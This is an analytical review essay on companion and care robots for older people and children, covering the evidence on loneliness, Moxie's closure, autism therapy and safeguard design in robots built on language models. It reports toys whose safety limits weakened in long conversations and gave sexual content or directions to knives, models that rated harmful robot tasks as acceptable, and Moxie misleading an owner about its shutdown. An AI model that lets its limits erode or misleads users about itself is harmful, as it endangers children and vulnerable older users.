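The use of talking robots in private homes has outpaced the evidence for them. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who received ElliQ through public agencies and healthcare organisations. Some of its authors worked for Intuition Robotics, which makes the robot. Of the 173 respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with ElliQ, 74% said their quality of life was better or much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

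The ElliQ survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many users would have felt less lonely anyway. It went to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and those who answered were more active users than those who did not. If none of the others felt less lonely, the share who did would be about 50% instead of 80%. ElliQ also asked the questions itself, and someone who thinks of the robot as a friend may not want to tell it that it has made no difference.

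New York's Office for the Aging reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This could mean that loneliness scores fell by 95%, or that 95% of users felt less lonely, which would be a much weaker claim. Some of these users were also among the 173, so the two results are not independent.

Tests of the robot ElliQ provide some evidence of attachment. About 200 people tried it in 2018 and 2019, and many of those who had kept it for at least six months considered it a friend, though its maker, Intuition Robotics, did not publish the results academically. Intuition Robotics gauges users' trust from how often, how regularly and how deeply they talk to ElliQ. The company cannot tell from these figures whether a user trusts the robot or has nobody else to talk to.

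Broadbent and colleagues report that some people were surprised or annoyed when the robot ElliQ started conversations, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found such behaviour intrusive or patronising. Broadbent and colleagues think ElliQ suits people who live alone and are not socially active, and call for randomised trials.

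Hyodol, a soft South Korean doll, invites attachment more openly. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes it as having a child's face and the voice of a granddaughter of about seven. It sings, asks how its user is feeling and reminds her to eat and take her medicine. It also alerts relatives or social workers if it detects no activity for 24 hours or hears phrases that suggest a risk of suicide. These alerts could save a life, but if a user confides in the doll without knowing about them, she is subject to what Danaher calls hidden state deception.

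A 2026 review, *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, describes a study that sorted users of the Hyodol doll into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression fell in some of these groups, but the declines were not statistically significant.

The same review reports better results for an AI care robot in a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. The 30 who received it improved more than the other 30 in loneliness, social isolation and depression. In interviews, they said they felt that somebody was there and that they had a daily routine again. Comparing the robot with a simpler device, such as a radio that gave reminders, would show whether the robot's conversation mattered or the routine was enough.

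Many studies in this field report favourable results, but few have strong designs. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, another 2026 review, found only four studies of robots, all with positive results. One was a case study and another relied on interviews. A third found a significant difference in loneliness between a control group and users of a robot parrot that hatches from an egg and grows up.

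### Robotic pets as a link between people

*Beyond Companionship* (Du, Amirhajlou and colleagues, 2025) considers a robotic pet that connects an older person with her family. A grandson in another city could speak through it or make it lift a paw to greet her. People who fear that robots will replace human company assume that the older person's relationship is with the robot, but this pet would support her relationships with her family.

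In interviews, six people in Germany, aged 63 to 77, described how they kept in touch with relatives and how they might use a robotic pet that relatives could control. One woman imagined feeling her family touch her gently through it. A man said the pet would be "acting like my grandson because he is controlling it". Participants wanted the pet in addition to calls and visits and did not want it to become an excuse for fewer of them.

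The design would also partly answer Sparrow's objection that robot pets deceive their owners, because when a grandson moves the paw remotely, the affection behind the gesture is real. But if software sometimes moves the paw, his grandmother may thank him for a greeting he never sent. Du and colleagues therefore want the pet to show who is connected and whether a person or a program is acting. They also want the older person to be able to refuse, mute or end a connection, because a relative who can move a robot around her home can also use it to watch her.

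The interviews show that some people can imagine using a robot this way, but they don't show that it would bring families closer. Nobody in the study used a working robot. The participants were interested in technology, five of the six were married, and none was chosen for being lonely or having dementia.

### Beliefs, visits and longer periods

The dementia trials measured mood, agitation and engagement, but not whether residents thought PARO was alive. Asking them may not work, since Wang and colleagues found that people with dementia can change their minds about a robot from one moment to the next. Researchers could instead watch for behaviour that depends on the belief, such as saving food for the seal or refusing to leave it alone. Moyle and colleagues already filmed every participant, so a similar trial could code this behaviour from the videos with little extra work. Researchers could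 then test whether the residents who benefit most are those who think the robot is alive.

Researchers can count visits more easily than they can measure beliefs. ElliQ users reported that it helped them connect with others, which is encouraging, but their reports do not show whether relatives visited more or less often. Researchers could assign some care homes to use robots and others to continue as usual, then compare the homes' visitor records. In private homes, they could ask relatives to keep a simple diary of calls and visits, starting before the robot arrives.

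The length of a study affects what it can show on both questions. Most of the trials that Kim and Jeon reviewed measured results when the sessions ended, after 16 weeks or less, and Kim and Jeon call for follow-ups three, six and twelve months later. ElliQ's respondents had owned the robot for more than nine months on average, but that study had no comparison group. The pleasure of a new robot fades within weeks, while families may change their habits slowly. A ten-week trial could record much of the benefit but end before a daughter who visited every Sunday starts visiting every other week.

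## Children's attachment to robots, robot therapy for autism, and the withdrawal of a robot

A robot can learn an 85-year-old woman's values by asking, because she usually knows what matters to her, but a seven-year-old is still forming values, partly from the people and things around them. Suppose a boy hates losing at board games and his robot learns to let him win. By adapting to him, the robot has also taught him to expect the same from his friends. Designers of robots that adapt to children therefore have to decide what the robots should teach, even if the company sells them as toys.

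Parents make most of the other decisions. They consent on the child's behalf, buy the robot, choose its settings and can take it away. They also have interests of their own, such as wanting a break from childcare. Children may find it harder than adults to judge what a robot is. They meet a home robot in a real-world setting, and Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, cite research in which children believed in unfamiliar beings more readily in such settings than in fantastical ones.

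*The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports a child-development expert's view that AI toys and robots hold real promise but may crowd out the human relationships children need most. Evidence to test this is scarce, according to *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), although such products are already in bedrooms, classrooms and daycares.

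### A robot that asks for help

*Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined which behaviour makes a child feel connected to a robot, in an experiment with 100 children aged 6 to 10 in the Chicago area. Each child and Misty II, a small robot with a screen for a face, played a tablet game in which they hunted for gold on separate grids. Every two minutes the robot had a staged problem in which it either lost its camera connection or didn't know which square to pick.

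The researchers varied whether the robot asked the child for help or announced that it would guess, and whether it described the problem neutrally or with emotion, for example by saying that it was scared. Afterwards an experimenter asked the children how close they felt to the robot, how much they trusted it and whether it would support them. The table shows average closeness on a scale from 0 to 3.

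| | Robot makes a guess | Robot asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| Emotional wording | 2.06 | 2.56 |

Children felt closer to the emotional robot when it asked for help, but asking made no clear difference when the robot's wording was neutral. Trust averaged 2.72 when the robot asked for help and 2.43 when it didn't, and emotion had no clear effect on trust. Nothing the robot did clearly changed how much support children expected from it.

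Under the proposal to limit simulated feelings, designers could still build children's trust by having a robot ask for help with a real fault, without pretending to be frightened. But a company that wants children to come back has a reason to add simulated fear. Of the two robots that asked for help, children were keener to play again with the emotional one (2.60) than the neutral one (2.04).

One session cannot show whether a robot displaces friends. The children felt closer to a close friend (2.70) than to the robot (2.34), though they trusted the two about equally. Older children felt less close to the robot than younger ones did. The sample was unusual, since about two thirds of the children had a main caregiver with a graduate or professional degree.

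### The reading robot that families kept

Some children's bonds with a robot last long after the novelty wears off. In 2021, twenty families with a child aged 3 to 6 took home Luka, a robot that reads with preschool children, for several months. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of these families four years later. The children were by then 7 to 10 and had outgrown the lessons, but 18 families still had the robot.

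Parents as well as children had become attached to the robot, and many families continued to charge it and switch it on. Some used it to play music or liked having it in the room, while others kept it as a memento of the years when their child learned to read. Some passed it on with a small ceremony, as a kind of retirement.

Charging a robot that is no longer used for its original purpose is better evidence of a strong bond than just keeping it, because people also keep old phones in drawers and feel bad about throwing away a working device. From the interviews, Luka seems to have ended up more like a favourite stuffed animal than a child's main companion. A child can love a stuffed animal without needing it every day.

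These families could also decide for themselves when the robot's job was over. The owners of Moxie could not.

### Moxie and its closure

Moxie, Embodied's robot for children, was 15 inches tall, with a blue body and large green eyes. It sold for $799. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that it used speech recognition, face recognition and a language model to hold open-ended conversations. Embodied wanted children to practise taking turns, making eye contact, managing emotions and solving problems. At launch the company expected a child to use it for 15 to 20 minutes about once a day, and later three to five times a week. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reports that the robot would get "tired" and go to sleep if a child tried to do too much at once, a small pretence that served as a safeguard against overuse.

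Evidence that Moxie helped children was thin. Embodied's *The Science Behind Moxie* describes a preliminary study in which the company's own occupational therapist assessed 12 children before and after six weeks with the robot and found improvements. That study had no comparison group. A second study involved more than 50 families.

In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) explained that Moxie's abilities depended on a constant connection to the company's servers, so the robots would stop working too. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that this would probably happen within days. The company could not offer refunds, but said it would try to prioritise recent buyers if someone bought its assets. It provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to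 their children, and added that its terms of service let it end the service without notice.

Parents posted videos of children crying and saying goodbye to the robot. Sara Harrison's August 2026 article on robot companions in MIT Technology Review recounts the reaction, and Longreads (2026) quotes one parent from it: "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Another parent hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye. Such videos show that some children suffered, but not how many, since parents are less likely to film a child who isn't upset.

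Moxie also gave a misleading answer about its own shutdown. In a video described by Popular Science, an adult owner asked the robot whether she should keep it on her shelf once the company turned it off. Moxie said that would be nice because they could keep chatting. A child who believed this would have kept waiting for the robot to answer. Embodied could have written and tested a truthful goodbye long before it ran out of money.

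Embodied had told owners that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally, but some weeks later it released software that let people do roughly that. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners could run the robot from home if they installed an update and set up the software before the servers shut down, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied offered no technical support and directed questions to Reddit. OpenMoxie therefore helped only families with the skills to set it up, and the other families' robots went silent.

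A new company, Moxie Robots, later took over. Its *About Us* page says Kush Taneja founded it in 2025, and trademarkregistration.app's *MOXIE ROBOT* (2025) records that it applied to register the name "Moxie Robot" that July. The company says it acquired the rights to the robot and has been gradually reactivating old units for a subscription of $39 a month or $348 a year. About 5% of robots may have missed an update they need.

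The reactivated Moxie has no record of the child, because Embodied's data did not pass to the new company and every family starts again as a new customer. This protects the privacy of children, who had told the robot a great deal and never agreed to share it with a second business. But a child who expects her friend back gets a robot that looks the same and can't recall her name. Families would not have had to lose either the privacy or the bond if each could have exported its own child's record before the closure and decided later whether to restore it.

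The new version also gives parents more influence over the robot. Parent and child talk to the same Moxie, which has one memory for both, and a parent can ask it through an app to change its behaviour. This is useful for stopping the robot from playing music all day, but a nine-year-old who tells it a secret may not realise that it uses the same memory when it talks to her mother.

### Who is responsible when a service ends

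Yang and colleagues asked 72 American adults who was responsible for the children's distress. In August 2025 they searched social media for videos of the closure, chose four clips of upset children and edited them into a four-minute film. The participants, balanced by gender, political affiliation and whether they had children, watched the film and answered open-ended questions.

Participants most often blamed the company, Embodied, but also named parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many thought Embodied should have managed its money better or built a robot that could work without the company's servers. One participant was appalled that developers had, in effect, programmed the robot to simulate death. Others thought Embodied should not have advertised a companion without warning parents how attached a child might become.

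Democrats tended to blame the company and wanted legislation or public support to prevent such failures. Republicans placed more responsibility on parents who had let their children become dependent, and preferred market solutions such as a $10 monthly fee. Parents in the sample focused on how to guide a child through the loss, for example with a counsellor or a managed phase-out. People without children more often criticised the decision to buy the robot at all.

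Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue after a company closes, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a final update with basic functions, open-source software or a government rescue. Opponents argued that a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers, that the attachment was unhealthy, or that children have to learn about loss.

The survey shows the range of arguments better than it shows how common each one is. It is small, and the film showed only distressed children. Yang and colleagues did not interview the families who lost a robot, partly to avoid harming grieving children.

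Yang and colleagues focus on preparing for a company's failure rather than rescuing it. Regulators could require a company to put money in escrow, buy insurance or document a transition plan before it sells such a robot. The robot should still be able to converse at a basic level, play and draw on its stored memories after the servers shut down. The researchers also want dashboards that show parents how often a child uses the robot and analyse the language she uses about it. These could reveal a worrying dependency, but they would also put the child under closer surveillance.

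Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. They found that companies carefully design users' first meeting with a social robot but give far less attention to the last. Because Embodied provided no structured ending, parents had to explain the loss, comfort their children and deal with the technical problems themselves. Cagiltay and colleagues recommend a planned ending that helps users detach emotionally.

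The company should carry most of this responsibility, because only the company can build an ending into the robot before anyone becomes attached to it. Parents can tell a child that the robot is a machine and may break, but they can't keep a server running. Opponents of continued service have a point about cost. Their objection to unhealthy attachment is a reason not to keep a robot running forever, but it doesn't justify ending the bond within days. Anyone who thinks a child depends too much on a robot should want the child to give it up gradually, with help.

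### Robot therapy for autism

Autistic children have taken part in more robot research than most other young users. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati review 304 studies from 2001 to 2024. Early studies mostly used short, highly structured sessions in laboratories or clinics, whereas more recent robots act more independently and stay with users for days or weeks.

Two home studies helped to start this shift. In *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot*, Scassellati and colleagues (2018) gave 12 families a robot each for a month. For half an hour a day, a child aged 6 to 12 and a caregiver played games with it that involved storytelling, ordering events and taking another person's perspective. The children became better at joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person, for instance by following their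 gaze) with adults when the robot was absent. The study had no control group.

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Clabaugh and colleagues (2019) worked with 17 children aged three to seven, also for about a month each. Their robot chose how hard to make each task and how much feedback to give using reinforcement learning, a method that tries different actions and favours those that have worked best. All the children improved at the skills the robot taught.

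Both robots personalised the difficulty of the activities, and Clabaugh's also personalised its feedback. Researchers had decided what the child should learn before the robots arrived, so a child who found the tasks pointless could get easier tasks but not different goals. In the terms used for older people's robots, only the manner of teaching adapted to the child.

The European project DREAM (2014–2019) tested robot therapy more rigorously, with a therapist supervising a partly autonomous robot. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that targeted joint attention, imitation and turn-taking.

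| | Clinic trial | Trial of a simpler set-up for schools or homes |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 69 | 63 |
| Average age | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Sessions | 12 | 5 |
| Result | Equivalent to standard therapy, with more engagement | Equivalent to standard therapy |

Before an equivalence trial begins, its designers set a margin *δ*, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. Two treatments count as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies between −*δ* and +*δ*. This is a stronger finding than failing to detect a difference, which can happen because a trial is too small.

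Two treatments can also be equivalent because neither works. Young children learn to imitate and take turns as they grow, and both groups might have improved without therapy. According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), the researchers cautioned that no group went without therapy. A human mediator also took part in the clinic sessions with the robot. The trials therefore support using a robot as an aid in adult-led sessions, but they don't show that a family can replace the adult with a robot.

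Other trials have had conflicting results on whether robots add anything. Kim and Jeon pooled five trials with a total of 151 autistic children and estimated an effect on social communication of *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.42. This range includes a large benefit and a moderate harm. Two of the five trials found strong gains, one in joint attention and the other in gestures. In a third, eye contact improved about as much with a robot as with a therapist.

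Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports a more favourable study, in which children who had robot sessions improved more than a control group and more than children who had comparable sessions with a human therapist. Another trial compared therapy with a live dog, therapy with a robot dog and no treatment. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, the live dog helped children's emotional attunement and regulation most on average, though some children responded strongly to the robot. A therapist could reasonably try a robot with a child who ignores people and animals, then drop it if it doesn't help. The 2026 paper *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* points to small trials and high risks of bias, and concludes that in practice these robots mainly hold children's attention.

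### What happened when families put the robot away

Holding a child's attention is useful if it leads to more contact with people. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 in China who had used Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin, for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned half of the families to keep using the robot as before and half to store it out of sight for eight weeks. The table shows average scores for the 40 children at the start and the 37 who provided data at the end.

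| Measure | Robot stayed | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by guardians | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by guardians | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes, out of 28 | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety, rated by guardians (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, while those whose robot was taken away became more interested in people. After his robot was taken away, one boy began bringing picture books to his mother and asking her to read. Another child, who still had his robot, could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

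This is the most direct evidence that a robot can compete with human company, but it has serious weaknesses. Guardians supplied most of the ratings and knew whether the robot was still there. Eleven of the 18 guardians in the removal group also reported doing more with their children, such as reading or playing outdoors, so the benefit may have come from this extra attention. Nine reported more time with tablets or television. The researchers had no usage logs, and they treat the idea that the robot displaced human contact as a hypothesis.

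Some of the changes are also suspiciously large. The children who kept Qrobot had already been using it, so little in their homes should have changed. Yet their self-ratings of anxiety and depression fell from 64 to 40 in eight weeks. They also rated the robot's usability at 98 out of 100, which may mean that young children give agreeable answers when an adult reads the questions aloud. The removal group gained about three points on the eye-reading test, which depends less on opinion.

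Guardians in the trial did not describe lasting distress. One recalled that her child asked where the robot was a few times and adapted after about a week. These findings may not fully apply to Moxie's owners, because the guardians in the trial had advice on how to respond, the children had known the robot for a few months at most, and families could have it back afterwards.

Meng and colleagues propose robots that encourage children to turn to other people. After a game about feelings, for example, the robot might send the child to ask her brother how his day went. They also want planned "off-ramps", so that a family can phase the robot out without losing the calm it brought. A company that built these from the start would already have a way to withdraw the robot if the company's funding collapsed, but it is harder to sell subscriptions for a robot that makes itself less necessary.

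### Whose goals the therapy serves

In the removal trial, more interest in people counted as an improvement. Many therapists would agree. A child who can share attention and take turns can learn from others more easily, and parents often worry that a child who can't will be lonely or bullied. Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *Sally and… Cozmo?*, took a similar approach, using a toy robot to teach 14 autistic children about false beliefs. In the stories they used, Sally puts an object somewhere, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The training was part of applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that breaks skills into small steps and rewards the desired response. The children improved more with the robot than with standard therapy alone.

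Many autistic adults reject the aim of making autistic children behave like other children. They object most strongly to training children to make eye contact, which some of them find painful or distracting, and to suppress harmless movements such as hand-flapping. They think this teaches a child to hide discomfort for other people's convenience. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he calls the double empathy problem. If he is right, therapy that changes only the autistic child treats a shared difficulty as the child's alone.

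The two sides partly disagree about facts. Therapists expect typical social skills to improve a child's later life, while critics expect years of practice at seeming typical to exhaust her. Trials that measure imitation after a few weeks cannot settle this. Researchers would have to follow children for years and ask them, once they were old enough, whether the therapy had helped. Even then, people could disagree about values, because someone might prefer a lonelier life to having to pretend.

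The way a robot measures success can favour one side of this dispute. In the DREAM clinic trial, smiling and eye contact counted as signs of engagement. *Emerging information technologies* describes pilot work that used the frequency of eye contact to find the best settings for a session. Suppose a girl listens best while looking at the floor. Even a highly personalised robot will work against her if it adapts its feedback to increase eye contact. It will keep interrupting her and will record progress when she gives in and looks up.

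Qrobot raises the same conflict in a harder form because, if Meng and colleagues' results are right, a family may have to choose between a calmer child and a more sociable one. A therapist who wants to build social skills would put the robot away. Someone who gives more weight to the child's comfort might leave it with her, particularly if anxiety keeps her from school. The child's own view should count for a lot, although a five-year-old who says she wants the robot cannot know what she might gain without it.

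For most families, it makes sense for the robot to adapt difficulty, pace and feedback while people choose the goals. Therapists and autistic adults could draw up the possible goals together, parents could choose among them, and the child could refuse an activity without the robot coaxing her back. Eye contact would probably stop being a goal in many programmes, but goals such as telling an adult that something hurts would remain, because a child needs to be able to do that whether or not she makes eye contact.

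## Whether safeguards hold in robots that run on language models

All four views require limits that stay in place as a robot adapts. The Andersons want every robot to respond the same way to the same kind of refusal, Misselhorn wants users to be able to override their own robots, a care home's residents may need a veto, and critics of simulated feelings want no robot to feign suffering. In a robot that runs on a language model, engineers have to build each limit into a particular piece of software, and how well it holds depends largely on where they put it.

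### One request through the chain

Suppose the resident's evening tablet is a heart drug, and she tells her robot that she'd like to skip it tonight. Speech recognition turns this into text. The robot's program then adds the designers' instructions, the recent conversation and her value profile, and sends everything to the language model. The model writes the spoken reply, and in some robots it also picks an action, such as calling a nurse, which separate software carries out.

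The easiest safeguard to add is a written instruction to the model, for example not to give medical advice. Qiu and colleagues found this approach common in care robots. Such an instruction will usually stop the model from telling a user that one missed dose does no harm. But the model's reply also depends on everything else it receives, so the instruction makes a bad reply less likely but doesn't rule it out. The models that Han and colleagues tested mostly failed to prioritize a particular value when it conflicted with the action they would otherwise have chosen. An instruction can also leave gaps. A robot that answers "That's up to you" has avoided giving medical advice but hasn't told the nurse about the missed dose.

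Designers can also restrict the model to approved sources. Van 't Klooster and colleagues, whose work Qiu and colleagues review, built a robot for osteoarthritis patients that bases its answers on a list of trusted hospital information. The resident's robot could use the leaflet for her heart drug to explain what to do about a missed dose instead of inventing an answer. But it could not learn from the leaflet that she also skipped yesterday's tablet, or whether it should report her.

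A third option is to sort what she says into categories before the model answers. If a classifier labels it as a refusal of medicine, the robot gives a reply that somebody wrote and checked in advance. If the classifier's confidence is low, the robot falls back on a safe reply, such as offering to fetch a member of staff. This handles a plain refusal well, but it may miss an indirect one, such as a promise made at ten o'clock at night to take the tablet "with my tea". The robot may also fall back too often, and if every fallback called a nurse, the nurses would soon stop coming. In a field deployment by Browne and colleagues, 47% of the intents in the robot's log ended in a fallback for lack of confidence.

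A robot can ask a user to confirm that she wants to skip her heart tablet. This catches a misheard word or the wrong tablet, but it doesn't help if she is confused about which day it is, because she will confirm the mistake.

Engineers can put a further check between the model and the motors, in ordinary code that the model cannot change. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) describes a wheeled robot whose language model can choose from only five actions: accompany someone, go to a place, fetch an item, alert staff or stop. The software accepts a destination only if it is on the robot's map, and it blocks actions that don't fit the situation, such as setting off somewhere during an emergency. The robot then asks the user what she meant.

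A check of this kind stops forbidden actions but not omissions. If the model chats about the pill and never proposes an action, the check has nothing to block. Liu and colleagues address this problem for falls by running a second model alongside the conversation. It examines camera images for falls and abnormal postures, and can interrupt the robot and trigger an alert. Similarly, a pill dispenser that reported an unopened compartment could catch a missed dose regardless of what the resident and the robot said to each other.

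A nurse who reviews the robot's record can catch errors that all the software missed, including a reply that was polite but wrong. But if she reads it the next morning, a dose missed the evening before is already twelve hours late. Review also takes staff time and reduces the resident's privacy.

Adding safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Take some invented figures. The model wrongly lets the matter drop in 5% of refusals, and a later check misses 10% of those errors. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of refusals go unnoticed (0.05 × 0.10). Now suppose that 2% of the time the speech software hears "I'm now taking it" when she said "I'm not taking it". The model and the check both work from the wrong text, and the share rises to about 2.5%:

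0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

Most of the remaining risk then comes from the microphone, so a better language model would barely reduce it. The dispenser would reduce it because it provides separate evidence.

### What studies of care robots report

Qiu and colleagues describe the safety mechanisms in recent care robots as relatively modest. Few studies report how their robots failed, how often they nearly failed, or when a carer should step in. Qiu and colleagues consider the 47% figure from Browne and colleagues valuable mainly because few teams publish such a number.

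Blavette and colleagues added a language model to a robot in a geriatric day-care unit. The robot's usability and acceptability scores rose, and it misunderstood people less often. Fewer misunderstandings make it safer in one respect, but neither score measures whether it would fetch help for someone who needed it.

Irfan and colleagues had older adults in Sweden hold open-ended conversations with a companion robot running on GPT-3.5. The robot often interrupted them, answered slowly or repeated itself, and some of its replies were incoherent, contained language errors or relied on outdated information. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models write far better replies, but interruptions also depend on how the software decides that somebody has finished speaking. If a woman says she will skip her medication, pauses, and then adds that her chest hurts, the robot needs to wait through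 the pause before replying.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their robot chose and carried out the right action in a simulated care facility. They gave it nine requests, ten times each, and compared it with a system that reacts to keywords. The table shows four of the nine.

| Request | Correct response | Keyword system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be taken to the restroom | Guide the user there | 10/10 | 10/10 |
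| "I feel dizzy." | Alert a nurse | 0/10 | 9/10 |
| "My leg hurts." | Alert a nurse | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| "I feel dizzy," followed by a request for heart medicine | Alert a nurse, then fetch the medicine | 0/10 | 8/10 |

Over all nine requests, the language model succeeded in 84 of 90 trials and the keyword system in 44. A robot with a completely predictable script would not have responded to any of the dizzy users. The results are a strong argument for language models in care, because people who need help often don't ask for it directly.

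The last row also shows the limits of checking actions. Fetching heart medicine was on the list and counted as a success, but the checks cover valid actions, known places and emergencies, not doses. Someone who is dizzy because she has already taken her tablet twice could get a third. To prevent this, the robot needs her medication record, or it should leave the medicine to the nurse it has just called.

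### Toys whose limits weakened

Outside testers have examined children's toys more closely than care robots. Testing the toys is somewhat urgent because 49% of 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or under had bought AI toys or were considering it, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, which bought four toys in 2025 and could fully test three: Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio.

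Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the child to an adult. The researchers then talked to them for ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail once a researcher had raised the subject, and introduced several that nobody had mentioned. Grok's safeguards mostly held. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next and immediately forgot a researcher's favourite colour, so a long conversation with it was more like a series of short ones.

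OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This complicates value adaptation, which requires a robot to remember its user. Miko's poor memory made it a duller companion but protected its safeguards. Designers could partly avoid this conflict by storing the value profile separately and starting each conversation afresh, so that the robot keeps what it has learned about the user without carrying over long exchanges.

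Kumma also failed in short exchanges. When asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and, in the same answer, advised asking an adult for help. It had apparently followed an instruction to mention adults but still gave out the information an adult was supposed to control. A care robot could make the same mistake by telling a resident to ask her nurse and then agreeing that one tablet won't matter.

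Murray and colleagues admit that children are unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and they present their results as samples because the toys' answers varied between attempts. Their tests show that a limit can fail but don't measure how often. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that 27% of the answers in its own toy tests were unsuitable for children, although every toy had safeguards. Testers who deliberately raise risky subjects will get a higher share of unsuitable answers than a family would in ordinary play.

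Kumma's failure proved fixable. FoloToy withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules (Hinduja, *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, 2026). When the group tested seven toys in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

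Two other toys in that round became less reliable as the conversation went on. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although its maker had promised a rigorous review after the first. A third toy, a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo, photographed a researcher while in a mode that its maker says prevents this. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys the group had flagged.

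So safeguards in language models do not have to weaken over time. But one manufacturer's repair does not fix another's product, and a company's promise to fix a fault is poor evidence that it has done so. Care robots' users are mostly not children, but the makers of these robots, like the toy makers, started from general-purpose models and added their own limits. A care robot's conversations may run for months, which could give its safeguards more time to weaken.

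### Harmful orders and written rules

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat people with different personal characteristics, and whether it would be acceptable for the robot to carry out various harmful tasks. The answers discriminated by characteristics such as disability and religion. They also rated seriously harmful tasks, such as taking away a person's mobility aid, as acceptable. The study did not observe robots at work, and the models it tested are now old.

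Taking away a mobility aid is a good example for care because the order may not sound malicious. A tired carer might ask the robot to put a resident's walking frame out of reach so that she stays safely in her chair. A model that refuses to steal a stranger's crutches may still agree to this because the carer has given a safety reason. To refuse, it would have to recognise that removing the frame restrains her.

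Some roboticists try to prevent such errors with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that guides the model's judgement of what a robot may do. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) derives these rules from data rather than relying on experts to write them. It introduces the ASIMOV Benchmark, a large collection of hazardous situations and instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with the benchmark 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people.

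The Andersons would approve of rules that a family or regulator can read and amend, but they might not like that generated rules beat human-written ones. Unlike their program, a language model has to interpret the rules each time. Given the rule "Respect the resident's choices unless serious harm is likely", a robot can call the nurse one day and not the next, depending on how the resident words her refusal. Even at the best score, nearly one judgement in six disagreed with the benchmark. Newer models may well do better, but a benchmark built around injuries is little help in deciding when to report a competent woman's missed tablet.

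Shutting down at a predefined limit used to be an adequate safeguard for robots, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Alexander Robey, a researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, argues that robots running on AI need several layers of protection instead. In care, shutting down can also put someone at risk. A factory arm is usually safe once it stops, but a care robot that stops when a resident refuses a heart tablet leaves that person without the tablet or a nurse.

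Small error rates also add up over repeated use. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. The same applies to conversation. If the resident asks to skip her tablet every evening for three months and the robot responds correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong response is

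1 − 0.98<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.84

This assumes that one evening's mistake doesn't affect the next. In a robot that learns from its user, it might.

### A robot that learns to agree

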